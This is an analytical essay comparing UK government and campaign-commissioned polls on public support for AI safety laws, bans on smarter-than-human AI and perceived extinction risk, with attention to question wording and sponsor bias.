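DSIT has published many findings it can't have wanted. In 2024 it reported that only 38% of people trusted the government and that confidence in the NHS's use of data had fallen. It also wrote that concerns dominate public perceptions of AI, and Trendall put that finding at the top of a news story. DSIT released detailed tables for the online and telephone samples, with separate online tables for each UK nation.

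Repeating questions also makes it harder for a sponsor to drop or reword one that has started to give awkward answers, because readers can notice the change. They can also notice changes in reporting, such as the new bands for the 0 to 10 scale, although few seem to have done so. Repetition also has a more basic benefit. Helen Miller-Bakewell of the Office for Statistics Regulation told Tarran (2023), in *Feelings about sharing data can be context and time dependent*, that a single survey or focus group is not enough.

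The tracker's formal status is weaker than its reputation might suggest. The third and fourth waves came out as "research and analysis", and the first two don't appear to have been official statistics either. The Public Engagement Survey is labelled as official statistics, but it doesn't have the higher status of accredited official statistics, which the Office for Statistics Regulation gives to figures it has assessed and found to comply with the Code of Practice.

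The difference affects who controls the release. For the Public Engagement Survey, ministers could see the figures no more than a day before publication. The fourth wave of the tracker came out four months after fieldwork ended, with a minister's foreword. Under the government's publication protocol for social research, which covers research of this kind, departments should publish their findings promptly, normally within twelve weeks of agreeing the final version. The protocol commits departments to publishing, but the department decides when a version is final.

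Members of the British Polling Council, an industry association for polling companies, have to name the client and publish the question wording, sample size, fieldwork dates, method and detailed tables within two working days of a commissioned poll's results becoming public. This applies whoever paid for the poll, so anyone can check a campaign group's poll for leading questions about as easily as they can check DSIT's survey.

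The council's rules don't stop a client from asking leading questions. They also apply only after a client publishes a result, so a campaign group can commission three polls and release only the one it likes. DSIT would find this harder with a survey it had told everyone to expect each year.

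## How the results compare with polls commissioned by campaigners and industry

The government's figures on whether AI needs new laws are close to the campaigners'. In the Public Engagement Survey, 80% of adults agreed that legislation is needed to make AI systems safer, and 59% agreed strongly. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, found 87% support for a similar proposal. There seem to be no comparable government figures on banning such AI or on the risk that it causes human extinction. Answers on these two topics also depend much more on how the pollster asks.

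### Laws to make AI safer

DSIT asked adults about three other purposes for legislation, and 55% strongly agreed with making AI development more transparent, 50% with preventing AI from replacing jobs and 49% with reducing bias. Another 21% to 23% tended to agree with each.

ControlAI's 87% figure comes from a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults in January 2025. *2025 Poll Results* (ControlAI, 2025) describes it as support for "a safety regime for AI development" but doesn't quote the survey question. *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025) more specifically describes a law that would require developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

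YouGov also did the fieldwork for *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), a report from Diffusion, which studies opinion on AI and advises politicians on how to talk about it. Stone says that philanthropy paid for the work and that no funder influenced it. Respondents chose between two statements, and 85% chose the one that began "We need strong laws to force companies to make AI safe and secure" and went on to say that voluntary guidelines aren't enough. The alternative, chosen by 10%, was that we should trust companies to innovate responsibly and government shouldn't stand in the way with more rules.

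The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, asked something different in their survey. NatCen, which ran the survey, describes it in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* The Ada Lovelace Institute's *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025) reports that 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute has a policy position too. Parker (2025), a member of its staff, argued in *Great (public) expectations* that AI must be "safe before sale".

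| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | What people endorsed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Engagement Survey | November 2025 to March 2026 | 30,698, random addresses | Legislation is needed to make AI systems safer | 80% |
| ControlAI | January 2025 | 2,344, opt-in panel | A law making developers prove safety before release | 87% |
| Diffusion | December 2025 | 2,911, opt-in panel | "Strong laws" rather than trusting companies | 85% |
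| Ada Lovelace and Turing institutes | October to November 2024 | 3,513, randomly recruited panel | Laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI | 72% |

Differences in wording could explain all of these gaps. ControlAI's proposal puts a specific duty on companies, much like the one on drug makers, and may appeal to people who find "legislation" somewhat abstract. Diffusion's question had no middle option, so people with a slight preference for laws had to choose laws or say they were unsure. The alternative to laws began by trusting companies, and was unlikely to attract much support when only 9% of people in ControlAI's poll trusted technology company bosses to act in the public interest on AI regulation. The question also had no good answer for people who think existing laws are adequate.

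Anyone who suspects ControlAI of inflating support for safety laws gets little help from the government's figure, which is only seven points lower.

DSIT's question is also open to acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, because it asked people how far they agreed or disagreed that legislation is needed. The effect is probably modest. If 10% of respondents would agree with any statement, 78% of the rest would have to agree with this one to produce the published 80%. For support among the rest to be as low as 50%, 60% of respondents would have to be agreeing out of habit. Diffusion asked people to choose between two statements, which mostly avoids the problem, and still found a large majority for laws.

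A more serious weakness is that DSIT, ControlAI and Diffusion all got these figures without mentioning the possible drawbacks of a law. Diffusion separately asked six questions that set safety against economic opportunity. People favoured regulation by between three to one and seven to one on the four questions with the clearest results, including those on independent oversight and child safety. They were split almost evenly on digital identity and on sharing NHS data with technology companies. Support for regulation therefore remains strong on some issues when the economy is mentioned, but not on all.

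### What happened to the 72%

People misdescribe the Ada Lovelace and Turing figure more often than the others. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Majority of British public support ‘laws and regulations’* gives the wording from the first wave, in 2022. The question was what would make people more comfortable with AI, and 62% picked an option about laws that ban some uses and set rules for AI in general.

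That question doesn't measure whether people want a law. People who are already comfortable with AI, or whom nothing would reassure, might support a law without expecting it to make them more comfortable. NatCen's summary of the later survey nevertheless says that 72% "support laws regulating AI use", although NatCen used the more accurate "more comfortable" in a press release. Stone calls the result support for AI regulation, and the Tony Blair Institute uses the phrase "stricter laws and regulations".

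The 72% figure probably understates support for regulation. Nearly nine in ten respondents to the same survey thought it important that government or regulators have the power to halt the use of AI, according to Computer Weekly's *UK public expresses strong support for AI regulation*. This presumably refers to particular systems rather than all AI.

Stone also presents the figure as part of a rising trend. He reports support growing from 62% to 72%, then cites the 89% who put safety before speed in the Ada Lovelace Institute's late 2025 polling, and adds his own 85% as the latest point. Only the 62% and the 72% come from the same question. That ten-point rise is decent evidence that opinion moved, but the later figures can't show that the rise continued. Stone argues that because different questions all give high numbers, the result is "not an artefact of how you ask". This supports the view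 that most people want regulation, but not that more people want it every year.

The 89% figure needs checking, because CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation* gives it for a different result from the institute's polling, support for an independent regulator with enforcement powers. Both results could be 89%. A year earlier, NatCen found that 58% thought an independent regulator should make sure AI is used safely. Opinion is unlikely to have moved 31 points in a year. The earlier question seems to have asked people who should be responsible, with companies and government among the options, whereas the later one asked if they supported a regulator.

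### Banning smarter-than-human AI

In ControlAI's poll, 60% of respondents supported outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, 63% supported prohibiting AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful, and 75% supported prohibiting AI that can escape its environment.

ControlAI reports that 73% of respondents in the same poll favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence", a term for AI far more capable than people. That is higher than the 60% who supported banning AI smarter than humans. The word "quick" may explain the difference. The 73% doesn't measure support for a ban, because someone who would accept slow, supervised development could still favour halting quick development.

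Even that figure is hard to interpret. Respondents could have taken "smarter than human" to mean a machine that outwits governments or a program that reads scans better than a doctor. Many may also have been thinking about the subject for the first time. The Center for Data Innovation's *2024 State of AI UK* (2024) found that 40% of UK adults hadn't known that anyone was trying to build superintelligence, and that only 21% thought trying was a good idea. The center is a think tank that usually opposes heavy regulation of technology, so its result is useful support for ControlAI's claim that the public doesn't want superintelligence. But the result doesn't show that the public wants superintelligence to be illegal.

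An early American test gives some idea of how much phrasing matters. In March 2023, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. YouGov asked Americans about it with three different wordings and found 58% to 61% in favour and 19% to 23% against. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works on AI risk among other causes, repeated the question in April with 2,444 US adults, but changed the wording to reduce the pressure to give the answer the question seemed to invite. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, whereas one of YouGov's versions said more than 1,000 had, and it briefly explained why other technology leaders disagreed. It found 51% in favour, 25% opposed and 20% neutral.

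Phrasing may therefore have changed the result by seven to ten points, but we can't be sure from this test because Rethink Priorities used a different panel and weighting method. One of YouGov's wordings had also already included a statement of opposition and still got 60%. Another reason for caution about the gap is that the same Rethink Priorities poll found 70% in favour of a federal agency to regulate AI, while Monmouth University had found 55% three months earlier with very similar wording. Differences between pollsters, or three months of news, can evidently change a result more than careful rewording does.

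If a more balanced question reduced support for ControlAI's ban by the same seven to ten points, support would fall to between 50% and 53%. Supporters would probably still outnumber opponents, because some of the other respondents would be unsure, but it would no longer be safe to say that "most people" support the ban.

### Extinction, prompted and unprompted

For *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024), Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them options to choose from. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work. After weighting, 9% named AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics, and 25% for cosmic events such as asteroid strikes.

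YouGov asks a similar question but shows people a list. The share choosing robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016, according to YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial intelligence…* (2023), to about 17% in 2023. The 2023 share is nearly double the unprompted figure, and this gap probably understates the effect of the list. Most people in the open survey gave three answers, while YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two, so other things being equal, the open survey should have produced higher percentages. It did for climate change, which scored 38% on YouGov's list, but it produced a lower percentage for AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find extinction from AI plausible once someone mentions it but not think of it themselves, or that they may think of it but be afraid of looking silly.

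Questions that mention both AI and extinction produce much higher figures. In YouGov's American polling from spring 2023, which set no time limit, 44% of respondents thought it very or somewhat likely that AI would cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities added time limits and found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten. When it asked for the single most likely cause of extinction, 4% chose AI.

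The word "concerned" is even vaguer. YouGov found that 46% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. That could mean they thought it was likely, or that they thought it would be very bad, as nearly everyone does. Rethink Priorities asked how much people worried about AI's negative effects in daily life, and 72% said little or not at all.

In Britain, YouGov asked about this again on 10 September 2026 in *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life…* (2026), which had people choose between "realistic" and "unrealistic". The question states both the cause and the outcome, and sets no time limit. A person who puts the chance at one in a hundred over the next few centuries could reasonably call it realistic. The answers can show whether people dismiss the idea, but they shouldn't be compared with the 9% to claim that fear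 of AI has multiplied since 2024.

Worry does seem to have grown, however. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* came out that month, after a week of public warnings about the technology. In the United States, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen since 2023 from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%.

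Still, most people do not think first of extinction when AI comes up. During the AI Safety Summit in late 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of humanity's survival, compared with 50% who thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. Good polls can give campaigners a large figure on extinction to quote and sceptics a small one.

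### The Tony Blair Institute's use of polls

Organisations that want more AI are just as capable of overstating a poll result. To its credit, the Tony Blair Institute gave prominence to findings from its own poll that don't help its case for faster adoption. In that poll, 39% of people saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% saw it as an opportunity, while 59% saw it as a risk to national security.

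The institute is less careful with other people's surveys. It found that among people in work, 56% of those who had never used generative AI saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of weekly users. It then cited a survey of children and DSIT's finding that digitally disengaged people are more anxious about AI, and concluded that the link between use and attitudes is unlikely to be a survey artefact. The link may well be real, but DSIT's small telephone sample is weak evidence for it. In 2024, the share of respondents who rated AI's effect on society positively was the same by telephone as online. The institute does acknowledge that people may use AI because they already like it, in which case getting more people to use it wouldn't increase trust much.

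On regulation, the institute accepts that the public expects government to lead and doesn't want companies to regulate themselves. It advises strengthening existing regulators instead of passing a "big, all-encompassing" AI bill. There are respectable arguments for that, but they don't come from the polls. DSIT asked whether legislation was needed, but neither its question nor the Ada Lovelace and Turing one distinguished between one law and several. ControlAI goes further in the other direction, calling its results a "public mandate" for targeted rules on the most capable systems. Both organisations use a broad public wish for control to support the particular design they already preferred, though only ControlAI claims that the public asked for it.

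### Two claims and the evidence for them

Suppose a researcher writing a policy briefing wants to say that "the public wants binding AI safety law" and "the public wants superintelligence banned".

For the safety law, the best source is the Public Engagement Survey. It asked about legislation directly, and it drew its sample from random addresses. People who answer official letters may be keener on government action than others, but it would take a very large bias to turn 80% into a minority. The commissioned polls fill some of the gaps. Diffusion's shows that the majority doesn't depend on an agree-or-disagree format, and ControlAI's that it extends to a specific legal duty. The 72% is best left out, or described as a finding about comfort. The tracker hardly helps, since its question about what governments should "carefully manage" isn't about law. The strongest sentence would be something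 like this:

In the government's 2025–26 Public Engagement Survey, 80% of UK adults agreed that legislation is needed to make AI systems safer. Two privately commissioned polls with different questions found support of 85% and 87%.

The researcher could accurately shorten this to "a large majority of UK adults supports laws to make AI safer". The results don't show that the public wants such a law urgently or supports any particular bill. Support for a law also doesn't imply much trust in the people who would enforce it. In Diffusion's poll, 80% didn't trust the UK government to be able to control AI.

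For the ban, only ControlAI's poll bears directly on the claim. The Center for Data Innovation's 21% makes it more believable, but the extinction polls don't add much, because a person can fear extinction and oppose a ban, or want a ban because of jobs. The evidence allows this:

In a YouGov poll commissioned by the campaign group ControlAI in January 2025, 60% of UK adults supported outlawing the development of smarter-than-human AI.

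A researcher citing ControlAI's poll has to name the sponsor and give the date, and shouldn't change "smarter-than-human" to "superintelligence". The worst option would be to merge the two claims into "government and independent polling shows the public wants safety laws and a ban on superintelligence". Each half has a source, but readers would wrongly assume that the government's 30,698 respondents had given a view on a ban. The researcher could leave out ControlAI's name only if a sponsor with no position on the matter had found a similar result, ideally with a question that also gave people a reason to say no.
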